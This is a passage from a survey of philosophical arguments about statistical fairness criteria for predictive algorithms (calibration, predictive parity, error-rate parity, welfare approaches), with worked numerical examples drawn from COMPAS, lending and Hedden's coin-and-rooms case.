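Eidelson's own explanation is based on patterned inequality, meaning inequality that follows socially salient identities such as race or gender. This pattern causes harms that a society with as much inequality but no such pattern would avoid. Employers treat a visible trait as a sign of low skill, and people with that trait, expecting rejection, invest less in their skills, which confirms the stereotype. Where social networks are segregated, one person's setback also reduces the opportunities of friends and relatives.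 Stigma leads outsiders to accept the group's hardship as normal or even to blame the group for it. Selecting people by merit tends to reproduce the pattern and so prolong these harms.

This objection concerns the future. It would be just as strong if the pattern had arisen innocently, and it does not depend on anyone having wronged the applicant who loses out.

The legal scholar Deborah Hellman gives the other explanation, which looks to the past. In Hellman's view, a person compounds an injustice by harming its victim further and taking the injustice or its effects as the reason to do so. Suppose being abused as a child predicts reoffending, so a state denies early release to prisoners who were abused. The prediction may be accurate, but the state is making these prisoners worse off because other people abused them. Hellman thinks this wrongs each prisoner personally.

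Eidelson tests this account by changing the example. The state now uses a personality test that measures a tendency to violence. One prisoner fails it but would have passed if he had not been abused as a child. The test would be just as useful in a world without child abuse. Eidelson sees no special wrong here. The state owes this prisoner what it owes anyone else who is equally badly off, equally responsible for their circumstances and equally dangerous. Eidelson attributes the unease about the original case to a general duty to avoid burdening people who are already badly off, and to the impression that the state accepts the abuse as just another statistic. Hellman has replied that compounding an injustice is wrong in itself, and that their intuitions may simply differ.

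Eidelson's and Hellman's accounts also differ on practices that involve no earlier wrong. An unnecessary minimum height for prison guards excludes many women, but their height is not the result of injustice. Eidelson can object to the rule because it keeps women out of traditionally male jobs, whereas Hellman's principle does not apply. Eidelson thinks that many of the patterns algorithms find do not arise from past injustice either. Criminal history, for example, would help predict reoffending even if past injustice had not influenced who has a record.

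Imperfect prediction makes the problem worse. Eidelson argues that disadvantaged groups usually make up an even smaller share of the predictable best performers than of the actual ones, because their successful members have less in common with other successful people and so look less promising in advance. In the worked example, if the numbers describe loans, group Y makes up 43 percent of the people who would repay (300 of 700) but only 33 percent of those who get a loan (250 of 750), even though the score is calibrated in both groups.

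Eidelson's objection depends on the facts of each case. Suppose a bank relaxes its criteria to lend to more Black applicants, but many of them default and lose their homes. Patterned inequality might then grow, and the objection would be a reason to keep the stricter criteria even though they produce a larger racial disparity. The argument also doesn't resolve Kasy and Abebe's complaint about inequality within groups. Eidelson acknowledges that pressure on employers to hire from disadvantaged groups mostly helps people who are nearly qualified already. An employer might do more for the worst-off by hiring on merit and giving them the money it saves.

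### Kasy's welfare alternative

In a 2024 review, Kasy restated the objection as a choice between two paradigms, using two hypothetical cases. In the first, a company's algorithm predicts which employees will contribute most to profits if promoted. It passes over two Black employees because it predicts that caring duties will limit their hours. In the second, a university admits minority applicants with lower predicted grades than it requires of others. Under the fairness paradigm, the company does not discriminate, because it is maximizing profit, but the university does, because it treats applicants with the same predicted grades differently. Kasy asks whether someone who wants to reduce racial inequality should accept those verdicts.

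The review supports the link between profit and fairness with a theorem. Let merit be 1 or 0, let w be the wage, and let regret be the profit an employer loses compared with one who knows everyone's merit. Then

PPV gap ≤ regret / min(w, 1 − w) × [1/P(hired, group 1) + 1/P(hired, group 0)]

where each P is a share of all applicants. Similar bounds hold for the gaps in FOR and in the two error rates. As regret approaches zero, so do all of these gaps, and Kasy infers that the conflict between fairness criteria vanishes as profits approach their maximum.

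The bound is informative only when prediction is almost perfect. With two equally large groups, half of each hired, and a wage of 0.5, the PPV gap can be at most 8 percentage points if the employer misjudges 1 percent of applicants. If the employer misjudges 12.5 percent, the bound reaches 100 points and allows any gap. COMPAS misclassified about a third of defendants. With errors on that scale, an employer can use its information as well as possible and still violate PPV parity because of infra-marginality, as Kasy acknowledges. PPV parity is therefore not equivalent to profit maximization, since complying with it can reduce profit. This does not affect the claim that a profitable and very unequal decision can satisfy PPV parity.

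Under the welfare paradigm, an evaluator asks how an algorithm changes the lives of everyone it affects, compared with the alternatives. This requires deciding whose welfare counts, how to measure it, and how much weight to give people who are worse off. One common approach is to average everyone's welfare after transforming it so that gains count for less the more a person already has. For example, when averaging the square roots of incomes, raising one income from $40,000 to $50,000 counts for slightly more than raising another from $100,000 to $115,000.

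Equal selection rates cannot replace this comparison. If one group starts out worse off by the value of a job, hiring from both groups at the same rate leaves the difference unchanged. Equal welfare would require hiring more from the worse-off group, which violates independence and usually sufficiency too.

These effects can be easier to estimate when an algorithm makes the decisions than when a person does, because the records contain everything the algorithm used. An evaluator can compare people with the same recorded features who received different decisions. But a strict cut-off produces no such pairs, so either the institution has to make some decisions at random or the evaluator has to rely on further assumptions. Kasy still sees a use for studying bias, as one of several mechanisms that may produce inequality, and allows that an evaluator could give some weight to the decision-maker's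 profits.

### Narayanan's case against the fairness frame

Kasy would replace one standard for judging algorithms with another, but Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, doubts that the algorithm is the right thing to judge. Narayanan describes co-writing the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* as an exercise in disillusionment. The essay, which appeared in a 2026 collection, argues that an algorithm's statistical properties are at best loosely connected to what happens to people.

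In Kentucky, for example, pretrial risk assessment benefited white defendants more than Black defendants. This was because judges in mostly white rural counties became more lenient after its introduction than judges in more racially mixed urban areas, not because the tool was more racially biased than judges' own decisions. Within a county, releases rose by similar amounts for both races. An audit of the scores alone could not have revealed that judges responded differently across counties.

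Narayanan also asks whether COMPAS would have been just if ProPublica had found no racial disparity. Detaining people for crimes they have not yet committed may be wrong whatever their race. To study when detention is justified, Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked survey respondents to choose between being the victim of a crime and spending time in jail. They concluded that only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify detention, and that no existing tool can identify people who pose that risk. A tool could satisfy PPV parity or separation even if every detention were unjustified.

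Other harms go undetected because each criterion applies to one system at a time. Employers mostly use automated video interviews and personality games to screen applicants for low-paid work in shops and call centers. Narayanan argues that even if such a tool treats every race and gender alike, it demeans the people who have to perform for a machine, who disproportionately have low incomes. Comparing the applicants for a single job would not reveal this harm.

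Narayanan still thinks the statistics can alert an auditor to a discriminatory system, but holds that institutions should never treat equal rates as constraints, partly because the acceptable amount of inequality is a political question. In 2016 Amazon chose neighborhoods for free same-day delivery based on cost and efficiency. The share of Black residents who lived in an eligible neighborhood was less than half the share of white residents who did. Narayanan considers this unjust because it perpetuates earlier racial inequality, but sees no scholarly way to determine how much of the disparity Amazon should remove, since researchers can devise a fairness definition to support almost any answer. The decision belongs to democratic politics. Redistribution is unpopular in the United States, so advocates who want more of it have to persuade the public.

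This argument also complicates Kasy's alternative, which requires someone to choose the welfare weights. Narayanan draws on a 1959 article by the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who argued that officials cannot rank their values in the abstract and discover them only by choosing between actual policies. Kasy and Abebe propose a method that fits this view better: working backward from an institution's decisions to the weights that would justify them, as a measure of whose interests have power over the algorithm. Suppose a health program costs $1,000 per patient. It enrolls one kind of patient, who gains 10 healthy days, and refuses another, who would gain 20. Those choices make sense only if a healthy day is worth more than $100 for the first kind of patient and less than $50 for the second. The public can then debate those figures without first agreeing on a theory of welfare.

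## Philosophers who defend calibration or equal predictive value, from 2021

Kasy and Abebe judge a decision by its effect on inequality. Several philosophers have asked more narrowly whether a predictor treats people unfairly because of their group, and which statistics would show it. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Hedden concludes that of the eleven criteria he considers, only group calibration might be a requirement of fairness.

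### People, coins and rooms

Hedden tests each criterion by asking whether a perfectly fair predictor can violate it. If so, fairness does not require that criterion. Real predictions about people are too controversial to serve as the test case, so Hedden uses coins. Chance decides which coin each person gets and whether that person goes to room A or room B. The coins are biased, and each is labeled with its true probability of landing heads. The predictor uses the labeled probability as the person's score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5.

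Room A has 12 coins labeled 0.75 and 8 labeled 0.125. Room B has 10 labeled 0.6 and 10 labeled 0.4. Suppose the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels indicate.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted heads | 12 people, 9 correctly | 10 people, 6 correctly |
| Predicted tails | 8 people, 7 correctly | 10 people, 6 correctly |
| Base rate (heads) | 50% | 50% |
| Selection rate | 60% | 50% |
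| PPV | 75% | 60% |
| FOR | 12.5% | 40% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Average score, people who get heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score, people who get tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |

Group calibration holds because a label means the same thing in either room. The other ten criteria fail, including PPV parity, FOR parity, both halves of separation, and independence. Yet the predictor ignores which room a coin is in and uses the only relevant evidence, and no other method could be expected to do as well. The criteria fail because the coins in Room A have chances of heads further from 0.5, which makes their flips easier to predict. This is another case of infra-marginality.

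The case therefore counts against the criterion that Northpointe relied on as much as against ProPublica's. It also shows that unequal base rates are not the only source of trouble, since the base rates here are the same. (Elzayn and Goldin's total is zero in this example. People who get heads score 0.17 higher in A than in B, people who get tails score 0.17 lower, and the two gaps cancel.)

PPV parity would require worse predictions. Nobody in room B has more than a 60 percent chance of heads, so room A's PPV would have to fall. One way to lower it would be to predict heads for about four of the eight people in A whose coins have only a one-in-eight chance of landing heads.

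A critic might object that predicting coin tosses raises no question of fairness because nothing is at stake. Hedden answers that such a critic already concedes that the predictor is fair. One could also attach prizes to the predictions without making them unfair to either room. Some philosophers hold that a belief can wrong a person even if nobody acts badly on it. Their standard example is the historian John Hope Franklin, who was hosting a dinner at his club in 1995 when a woman mistook him for staff and asked him to fetch her coat.

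Hedden grants that rooms are unlike races, since nobody has been oppressed for being in room A and the room has no influence on the coins. But a single exception is enough to refute the claim that fairness always requires PPV parity. The argument leaves open whether a gap in PPV can be evidence of some other unfairness.

### Equal evidential import

Calibration survives the coin case, but that alone is not a reason to require it. Hedden's argument for requiring it is about evidence. If a score of 0.6 went with a 60 percent chance of reoffending in one group and a 40 percent chance in another, a judge would need to know a defendant's group to know what the score indicated. Hedden thinks that giving people scores with different evidential import seems to amount to treating them differently because of their group.

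Hedden notes that this argument may support only sufficiency of the score. On this view, group calibration combines sufficiency, which is a fairness requirement, with an accuracy requirement.

The argument is also hard to reconcile with the coin case. A prediction of heads is stronger evidence in room A, where it is right 75 percent of the time, than in room B, where it is right 60 percent of the time. Hedden accepts this difference in evidential strength as perfectly fair. A natural explanation is that the labels can still be consulted, and anyone who has read a person's label learns nothing more from knowing the room.

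But suppose the predictor reported only two scores, and gave 0.68 to everyone with a label above 0.5, because 15 of those 22 people get heads. That score would be too low for Room A and too high for Room B, so the predictor would violate even sufficiency. Hedden's argument does not cover this predictor, since it is no longer the best one possible. The predictor still handles both rooms in the same way, though, so its fault seems to be that it throws away useful information, rather than that it treats anyone differently because of their room.

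Calibration can also conflict with the idea that a fair predictor should ignore group membership. Suppose the coins have no labels, but everyone in room A has a coin with a 0.1 chance of heads and everyone in room B has one with a 0.3 chance. A predictor can give calibrated scores for both rooms only if it uses the room. Hedden considers that this might be a real dilemma, in which any predictor is unfair in some respect, but is more inclined to conclude that a fair predictor need not ignore group membership. Similarly, the diabetes model was miscalibrated for Asian and white patients until it included race.

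The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen would instead give up calibration, arguing in *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness* that people do not think a lack of calibration in ordinary hiring entails unfair bias, and that it is hard to see why an algorithm should be held to a different standard. The argument concerns only miscalibration that results from different base rates, as it would in the unlabeled rooms. It assumes the ordinary view of hiring is correct, and someone convinced by Hedden could revise that view.

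### Whether the coin case applies to people

Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, accept Hedden's logic but deny that it matters much for machine learning. They compare his argument to finding a healthy red whale, which refutes the claim that every healthy whale is blue but does not rule out another, more common kind of whale that must be blue to be healthy.

Their two kinds of prediction differ in where the data come from. One can learn a coin's bias by tossing it a thousand times, or by tossing a thousand identical coins once each. With people, the first method is rarely possible. To estimate the chance that a 50-year-old will die of cancer within ten years, a researcher has to count deaths among other people of that age. COMPAS also depends on the records of thousands of other defendants. The labels in Hedden's case, by contrast, describe each person's own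 coin.

Viganò and colleagues think this difference matters morally because people have a claim to be treated as individuals. They imagine a car insurer with two pricing models. One uses only the customer's own driving history, while the other uses the records of similar drivers, so a careful driver may pay for the accidents of others of the same age. They think the second approach is wrong unless there is a good enough reason for it. Saving a life can be such a reason, so a doctor in an emergency should use statistics about other patients if this improves the patient's chance of survival.

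Suppose a prediction based on other people's data raises the chance of preventing some serious wrong from 60 to 80 percent. Viganò and colleagues end by suggesting that this benefit may not be enough to make the prediction fair, and that the harm from its mistakes may also have to be proportionate across groups. Separation could then be a necessary condition for fairness. They claim only that the coin case does not rule this out.

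However, Hedden's paper contains a second version of the case, which *People are not coins* does not discuss. In this version, any calibrated tool predicts whether defendants will reoffend, and the defendants are randomly assigned to two rooms. Depending on who ends up in which room, the tool may violate every criterion except calibration. Some defendants may have been treated unjustly earlier in life, but the tool does not wrong anyone for being in room B. The tool could well be trained on other people's records, so the source of the data cannot by itself make PPV parity or separation necessary.

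The critics would do better to rely on the difference Hedden concedes, which is that race and sex, unlike rooms, have a history. It is also unclear how equal error rates would remedy the wrong the critics describe, because the careful driver would still be paying for other people's accidents. And since they propose separation as the criterion, their argument would give little support to PPV parity even if it succeeded.

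### When breaking calibration discriminates

Loi and Heitz (2021), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, test calibration against Lippert-Rasmussen's general definition of discrimination. Roughly, a person discriminates by treating someone worse than others because of that individual's membership in a socially salient group, if the act is motivated by hostility or a belief that the group is inferior, or if many such acts would make the group worse off than others. Loi and Heitz find that violating sufficiency of a score is sometimes, but not always, discrimination under this definition.

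In their first case, Ann and Bob use a service that estimates how likely they are to enjoy a film. Watching a film they like is worth 1, watching one they dislike is worth −1, and not watching is worth 0. If the chance of enjoyment is *p*, watching has an expected value of

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

so they should watch whenever *p* is above 0.5. If every value of *p* is equally common, this rule earns an average of 0.25 per film offered.

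The scores are calibrated for women but not for men, and Bob does not know this. If his scores are 0.2 too high, he watches every film he has more than a 30 percent chance of enjoying, and his average falls to 0.21. The service leaves men worse off than women because they are men, which is discrimination under the definition.

A miscalibrated score would harm Bob only if it moved a film across his cut-off. But because cut-offs vary, almost any error will mislead some of the men. For example, someone with a good book to read, worth 0.5, should watch only if *p* is above 0.75.

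Equal error rates would not prevent the harm either. The service could wrongly recommend the same number of films to men and women, while the men had about a 10 percent chance of enjoying theirs and the women about 40 percent. The average loss per mistake would then be 0.8 for men and 0.2 for women.

In the second case, a judge uses a label of high or low risk to decide which prisoners to release. The designers set different cut-offs for men and women so that the label has the same false positive and false negative rates for both. Because men and women reoffend at different rates, the label must then violate sufficiency. Loi and Heitz count one unit of harm when a prisoner who would not reoffend stays in prison, and no harm otherwise. Because the false positive rates are equal, they conclude that the label leaves neither sex worse off, so using it is not discrimination.

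This conclusion holds only if the comparison is limited to prisoners who would not reoffend. Suppose groups X and Y from the worked example both had a false positive rate of one third. The label would then wrongly keep 200 of the 1,000 people in X in prison and 233 of the 1,000 in Y, because Y has more members who would not reoffend. The definition seems to require averaging over everyone in each group, and on that average Y is worse off.

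The argument works if the court uses a different rule. In the original example, the court flagged all 500 members of X who scored 0.6. If it flags only 250 of them, chosen at random, it wrongly detains 100 people in each group of 1,000, so the average harm is equal. PPV is still 0.6 in both groups, but FOR is 33 percent in X and 20 percent in Y. The decision therefore violates sufficiency without leaving either group worse off by Loi and Heitz's measure.

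Loi and Heitz suggest that the important difference between the cases is who uses the score. Ann and Bob use it to make their own decisions, so they need to know what the number means. The prisoners never use the score, and the decision is what matters to them. The score itself also loses calibration in the first case, while in the second the underlying score can remain calibrated and only the label violates sufficiency. Hedden could therefore accept both verdicts.

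### Long's case against equal false positive rates

Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, denies that false positive rates measure anything about fairness. The judge case depends on the assumption that they measure how much harm a procedure does to a group. For Long, a fair procedure uses its cut-off to give proper weight to the interests of the people it puts at risk, so the worse a false positive is for someone, the higher the cut-off should be.

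If mistakes are equally bad for both groups, both should face the same cut-off. Calibration is then necessary, because a miscalibrated score has the same effect as different cut-offs. Suppose that 80 percent of white defendants with a COMPAS score of 8 would be rearrested, but only 60 percent of Black defendants. A judge who does not know this detains everyone who scores 8 or more. For a defendant with an 8, the chance that detention is a mistake is then 40 percent if the defendant is Black and 20 percent if the defendant is white. The effect is the same as using a calibrated score and detaining Black defendants from 6 upward but white defendants only from 8.

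Long also accepts that different cut-offs can be right for different groups. There are many reasons to think that detention does more harm to Black defendants and their communities, which might justify a higher cut-off for them. This justification depends on how much harm mistakes do, and it would apply whatever the base rates were. But equalizing false positive rates changes the cut-offs without regard to anyone's interests.

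Long's main example is a teacher who grades two sections of a course. Every paper deserves an A or a B, and in each section 80 percent of the Bs the teacher gives are correct.

| | Section 1 | Section 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that deserve an A | 20 | 10 |
| Papers that deserve a B | 10 | 20 |
| Bs given | 10, of which 2 are wrong | 20, of which 4 are wrong |
| Share of Bs that are wrong | 20% | 20% |
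| Share of A papers that get a B | 10% | 40% |

Filbert, a student in section 2, wrote an A paper and got a B. He complains that A students in his section were four times as likely to get the wrong grade as those in section 1. Long replies that Filbert has no reason to wish he had been in section 1, because a B had a 20 percent chance of being wrong there too. If the teacher had graded section 1 more harshly, giving 12 Bs of which 3 were wrong, a B there would have had a 25 percent chance of being wrong. Filbert should then prefer section 2, even though its false positive rate would still be higher (40 percent against 15 percent).

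Long builds a general argument on this. If a higher false positive rate gives the members of a group no reason to wish they belonged to another group, it gives them no grounds to complain that the procedure is unfair. If no member has such grounds, unequal false positive rates do not by themselves make the procedure unfair.

Long is right that Filbert has no reason to prefer section 1 if the A papers in section 2 were closer to the borderline, because Filbert's paper would then have received a B in either section. But if the teacher was stricter with equally good papers in section 2, Filbert would have done better in section 1. Long doesn't say which was the case, and the share of wrong Bs can't settle it, because it is 20 percent either way. By Long's numbers, 10 percent of the As in section 1 are wrong (2 of 20), compared with 40 percent in section 2 (4 of 10). The grades therefore satisfy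 PPV parity but not sufficiency, so a grade does not mean the same in both sections.

A second argument avoids this difficulty. If a government used COMPAS to give money to people at high risk of rearrest, equalizing the false positive rates would require a higher cut-off for Black defendants. The government would then refuse some of them money while giving it to white defendants with the same risk. Long thinks fairness provides no reason at all to do this. On this account, equal false positive rates seem attractive in the actual COMPAS case because the group with the higher rate happens to be disadvantaged and the decision happens to be a burden.

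Long also explains why equal false positive rates are intuitively appealing. If 150 people are known to be fit for a trip and 30 of them have to stay behind, the fair solution is a lottery in which men and women have the same chance of being left out. Equal false positive rates look like such a lottery. But a court does not know which defendants are harmless, and has to weigh two possible mistakes in every case.

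False positive rates can still matter indirectly. If a community loses many harmless people to detention, each further mistake may do more damage there, which would justify a higher cut-off. Contrary to what Long states, a calibrated score does not always produce a higher false positive rate in the group with the higher base rate. If the ten coins labeled 0.4 in Hedden's room B were labeled 0.3 instead, B would have the lower base rate (45 against 50 percent) but the higher false positive rate (36 against 30 percent). Camp's result, described earlier, shows that Long's statement does hold for scores of a common kind.

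### Hinsch's single test

Unlike Hedden and Long, Hinsch (2026) argues in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination* that fairness requires PPV parity for decisions. Hinsch holds that a procedure is fair only if its predictions succeed reasonably often, and that it avoids discrimination only if they succeed equally often in every group. Hinsch measures success by predictive value. Officially this includes both PPV and NPV, which makes the test sufficiency of the decision, but the argument deals only with false positives. In 2023 Hinsch defended a test based on error rates, and now regards that as a mistake.

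Hinsch's motivation is partly practical. If several incompatible criteria were equally valid, a company that has to certify its own product could choose whichever one suits its business, which Hinsch calls "fairness shopping". Hinsch also rejects the common strategy of hiding sex or race from the algorithm, and holds that sex may count for or against an applicant if it helps to predict performance and the predictions are equally reliable for women and men. Predictions often don't meet that condition, and Hinsch cites research from 1992 which found that tests of cognitive ability tend to predict job performance less well for women.

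The central argument is about how to measure a person's risk of being wrongly classified. The false positive rate gives that risk only for people who do not have the outcome, and if anyone knew who they were there would be no need for a prediction. Without that knowledge, one can multiply the rate by the share of people who do not have the outcome:

risk before the result is known = (1 − base rate) × false positive rate

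Hinsch objects that this ignores the algorithm's result. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap held that a probability estimate should use all the available evidence, and once the algorithm has flagged someone, the evidence includes the flag. The risk of error for that person is then the false discovery rate, 1 − PPV. If this rate is higher for women than for men, flagged women bear a greater risk of an unjustified disadvantage.

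In the worked example, before the result is known, a person's risk of being wrongly flagged is 0.6 × 33 percent, or 20 percent, in group X, and 0.7 × 14 percent, or 10 percent, in group Y. After a flag, the risk that it is wrong is 40 percent in both groups. The two formulas measure different risks, though Hinsch treats them as estimates of the same risk and the first as the poorer one. A judge considering a flagged defendant needs to know the second risk. People deciding whether to accept a procedure before it has scored anyone could reasonably ask about the first, which is twice as high for members of X.

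Hinsch also argues that unequal error rates may reflect only unequal base rates, whereas equal predictive values guarantee that a bank rates women lower only if women repay less often. This is correct if both PPV and FOR are equal, but PPV parity alone does not guarantee it.

The coin case is a serious problem for this position, and Hinsch does not discuss it. The predictor reads everyone's label in the same way, but a prediction of heads is wrong 25 percent of the time in room A and 40 percent in room B, so by Hinsch's test it discriminates against the people in B.

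Carnap's principle makes the problem worse. The evidence about a person in the coin case includes the label as well as the prediction, and someone with a coin labeled 0.6 has a 40 percent chance of getting tails in either room. Using all the evidence therefore leads to calibration of the score, Hedden's criterion, and not to PPV parity. Hinsch's argument works better when the score is unavailable, for instance if an employer sees only "recommended" or "not recommended". A gap in PPV can also reveal a correctable fault, such as a shortage of data about successful women, although the coin case has no such fault.

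### The passenger who knows he is innocent

Hinsch considers a person who has better information than the algorithm. An airline passenger knows that he is not carrying a bomb, so for him the risk of a false alarm is the false positive rate. The security staff cannot verify what he says and have to estimate the risk differently. Hinsch denies that the passenger's estimate should prevail, because nobody can have a general duty to act on what other people know about themselves. In many other cases the person has no such knowledge. A bank, for example, may predict better than its customers whether they will repay.

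This is a good reason for the staff not to take the passenger's word. It is a less convincing reply to a complaint about how the airport designed its screening, because a designer can compare two groups' false positive rates without knowing which passengers are innocent.

Suppose that a million passengers from each of two groups pass through the airport, that ten in each group carry a bomb, and that the system catches all of them. It also stops 1,000 innocent passengers from the first group and 10,000 from the second. The risk that an alarm is false is 99.0 percent in the first group and 99.9 percent in the second. Hinsch allows for a range of tolerable differences, and this one looks negligible, although the system stops innocent members of the second group ten times as often. PPV, the chance that an alarm is right, differs by a factor of ten (1 percent against 0.1 percent), so the verdict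 depends on which of the two measures one compares. In screening for very rare events, comparing the risk that an alarm is false can miss most of what an innocent person would complain about.

### Separate demands of distributive justice

Hinsch thinks a procedure that passes the test is acceptable only if its results also meet two demands of distributive justice.

The burdens on individuals have to be proportionate to what the procedure achieves. An average is not enough to show this, because the same decision can hurt some people far more than others. A low credit rating due to frequent house moves is a nuisance to a well-paid professional but can do lasting damage to someone with a low income. Hinsch thinks philosophy cannot determine how large a burden is too large, and leaves this to common sense and a fair political process.

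The burdens must also be compatible with a just distribution across society. Even if every promotion were procedurally fair, it would still matter if nearly all senior managers were men, because their decisions affect everyone and tend to reflect the interests of people like them. Hinsch infers a principle of proportional representation for such positions. The claim belongs to individuals, who are entitled to have their groups enjoy a fair chance of advancing their interests. Hinsch rejects the idea of unfairness to a group as such, because a procedure could then be unfair to a group without being unfair to any of its members.

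If an algorithm overlooks a larger share of qualified women than of qualified men, fewer women become executives. Hinsch considers this a question of justice whether or not the predictive values are equal. An institution could therefore pass Hinsch's test of procedural fairness and still have to change its decisions because the algorithm's error rates are unequal.

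## Philosophers who put errors and injustice first, from 2020

Hinsch treats unequal error rates as a problem of distributive justice that procedural fairness does not resolve. Other philosophers think that errors, and the injustice that often underlies them, bear on fairness itself. They give different reasons, and not all of them want equal error rates.

### What to believe and what to do

In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, Hellman (2020) argues that the two sides in the COMPAS dispute were answering different questions. Predictive parity, which for Hellman can include FOR parity, helps a judge decide what to believe about a defendant. Fairness usually concerns how to treat people, and a belief doesn't settle that. A doctor may recommend rabies shots for a baby who slept in a house with a bat, although the baby almost certainly does not have rabies, because untreated rabies is fatal.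 A juror who is 75 percent sure that John punched Bill should find John liable in a civil suit but acquit him in a criminal trial, because a mistaken conviction is much worse than a mistaken award of damages.

Hellman illustrates the dispute with an invented test given to 100 Greens and 100 Blues. A positive result could be a diagnosis or a prediction that a prisoner will reoffend.

| | Greens | Blues |
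|---|---|---|
| True positives | 60 | 16 |
| False positives | 20 | 5 |
| False negatives | 6 | 22 |
| True negatives | 14 | 57 |
| PPV | 75% | 76% |
| FOR | 30% | 28% |
| False positive rate | 59% | 8% |
| False negative rate | 9% | 58% |

The test nearly satisfies sufficiency, but most of its mistakes about Greens are false positives and most of its mistakes about Blues are false negatives. If officials use it to decide who stays in prison, most of the people wrongfully detained will be Greens and most of those wrongfully released will be Blues.

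This matters to Hellman because the balance between the two kinds of error expresses a judgment about their costs. The jurist William Blackstone thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. Airport security accepts many false alarms to avoid missing one terrorist. Requiring proof beyond reasonable doubt for white defendants but only a probability of guilt for Black ones would plainly be discrimination. Hellman thinks that applying Blackstone's ratio only to white defendants would be the same wrong. Fairness therefore requires weighing the errors alike for each group, and the obvious check is whether the ratio of false positives to false negatives is equal across groups. Hellman calls this equality error ratio parity.

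Hellman explains that the check is unreliable because the ratio also depends on who is in the group, so an unequal ratio is a sign of unfairness but not proof of it. If the police arrested the first 100 people they met on the street, a court applying its usual standard of proof would produce a very different ratio than it does with real suspects. In the worked example, the court applies one cut-off to everyone, yet it makes two false positives for every false negative in group X and two false positives for every three false negatives in group Y.

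Hellman thinks the sign still creates two obligations when the group has suffered discrimination. One is to check the data more carefully for label bias. The other is to hesitate before using even accurate data, because doing so may compound an earlier injustice. For instance, a tool might count low education against Black defendants who left school early because their schools were bad. Using neighborhood as a factor can also compound an injustice. *Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) cites studies finding that people who grew up in redlined areas are more likely to become victims of violence as adults, even after accounting for individual characteristics.

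Unequal predictive value worries Hellman less. Suppose a professor sets an exam that measures women's knowledge more reliably than men's. Whether it is unfair to men depends on whether it gives them worse or better grades than they deserve. If it inflates the grades of ill-prepared men, a well-prepared man can no longer stand out from them. But neither can a well-prepared woman, provided that whoever reads the grades doesn't know the students' sex. Both can complain that the exam is inaccurate, but the man can't complain that it treats him worse than her. Hellman allows that unequal accuracy could be unfair in some cases.

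The best reply to Hellman is that she separates belief from action too sharply. Her own example of discrimination is a court that needs less confidence to convict Black defendants. A judge who applies one cut-off to a miscalibrated score does the same without knowing it, as Long pointed out. Weighing errors equally therefore seems to require that the score satisfy sufficiency, at least when the judge has no other evidence. It does not require that the decision satisfy PPV parity, so Hellman's argument is stronger against that criterion.

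Error ratio parity would also be a poor target. When base rates differ, reaching it often requires different cut-offs for people with the same risk, and Hellman argues that US constitutional law forbids race-specific cut-offs. Hellman would rather let an algorithm use race to decide which other facts are informative. For example, if unstable housing predicts reoffending among white defendants but not Black ones, the algorithm should count it only for white defendants. That would make the predictions more accurate and tend to improve calibration too.

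### Caring equally about each group

Babic and Johnson King (2023), in *Algorithmic fairness and resentment*, also start from the weight a decision-maker gives to errors. They combine Becker's account of discrimination as a preference with the philosopher P. F. Strawson's idea that people feel resentment when others fail to show them goodwill. On their theory, fairness depends on the decision-maker's attitudes, specifically how much they care about the plight of one group relative to another, and not on the outcomes each group gets. A decision-maker who cares about the groups unequally will apply different cut-offs to them.

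A judge's cut-off for detention depends on how bad the judge considers each of the two possible mistakes. If the judge considers wrongful detention three times as bad as wrongful release when the defendant is white, the cut-off is 75 percent, the risk at which detention and release have the same expected harm. If the judge considers the two mistakes equally bad when the defendant is Black, the cut-off is 50 percent. Unless detention really does more harm to white defendants, the lower cut-off means that the judge cares less about Black defendants.

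On this account, neither half of sufficiency measures what matters, because infra-marginality means that the cut-off a judge applied can't be inferred from PPV or FOR. The threshold test estimates the cut-offs directly, so it comes closer to providing the evidence the theory needs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Babic and Johnson King treat a difference in the ratio of false positives to false negatives as prima facie evidence of unfairness. Such a difference can only be indirect evidence, because base rates also affect the ratio.

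Equal concern does not seem to be enough for fairness, however. Even if the hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied had cared equally about all its patients and applied one cut-off to everyone, it would still have needed a test of calibration for illness to find the fault in its scores. One could answer that a hospital that really cared would have checked, but that would make a calibration test part of what caring requires.

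### Qualified people who cannot show it

The philosopher David Gray Grant argued in 2023 that fairness requires a form of equalized odds, based on a complaint Grant calls "evidentiary unfairness". As the Stanford Encyclopedia explains it, disadvantaged people often have fewer of the features that predict good outcomes. Living in a poor neighborhood, for instance, predicts both reoffending and failure to repay loans. A poor person who would repay has trouble showing it because the available evidence makes that person look like neighbors who would not, while an equally reliable person from a rich neighborhood doesn't have this problem. A procedure that relies on this evidence is unfair to the poor person if equally qualified people should have the same chance of getting what they qualify for.

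Grant changes the usual definition of equalized odds to meet the objection from infra-marginality. Instead of grouping people by their eventual outcomes, Grant groups them by whether they qualify at the time of the decision. When the prediction is about future conduct, whether they qualify depends on their real chance of the outcome. A prisoner with a 5 percent chance of reoffending may qualify for release even if he later reoffends. In Hedden's coin case, the predictor puts every person on the correct side of the 0.5 cut-off, so it makes no errors in either room by Grant's definition, and the case does not refute this version of equalized odds as it does the standard one.

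The redlining example shows how this version differs from sufficiency. Suppose the bank has no financial records and can see only where applicants live. Applicants qualify if they have at least an 80 percent chance of repaying, which is true of everyone with a strong financial record and no one with a weak one. Lending by neighborhood is then the most profitable policy, and it still satisfies sufficiency. The policy is unfair by Grant's criterion because it refuses qualified Black applicants far more often than qualified white ones, even though the bank has no bad motive and uses all the information it has.

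Reich (2021), in *Affirmative Action vs. Affirmative Information*, shows that when predictions are uncertain, groups with lower average outcomes typically have higher false negative rates, where a positive prediction is the favorable one. Leaving demographic variables out of the data does not correct this.

Complying is a problem because, if the bank considers neighborhood at all, it can equalize the odds only by treating Black and white applicants from the same neighborhood differently. The table shows one way to do this.

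| | White applicants | Black applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Loans in North (82% would repay) | 467 of 800 | 200 of 200 |
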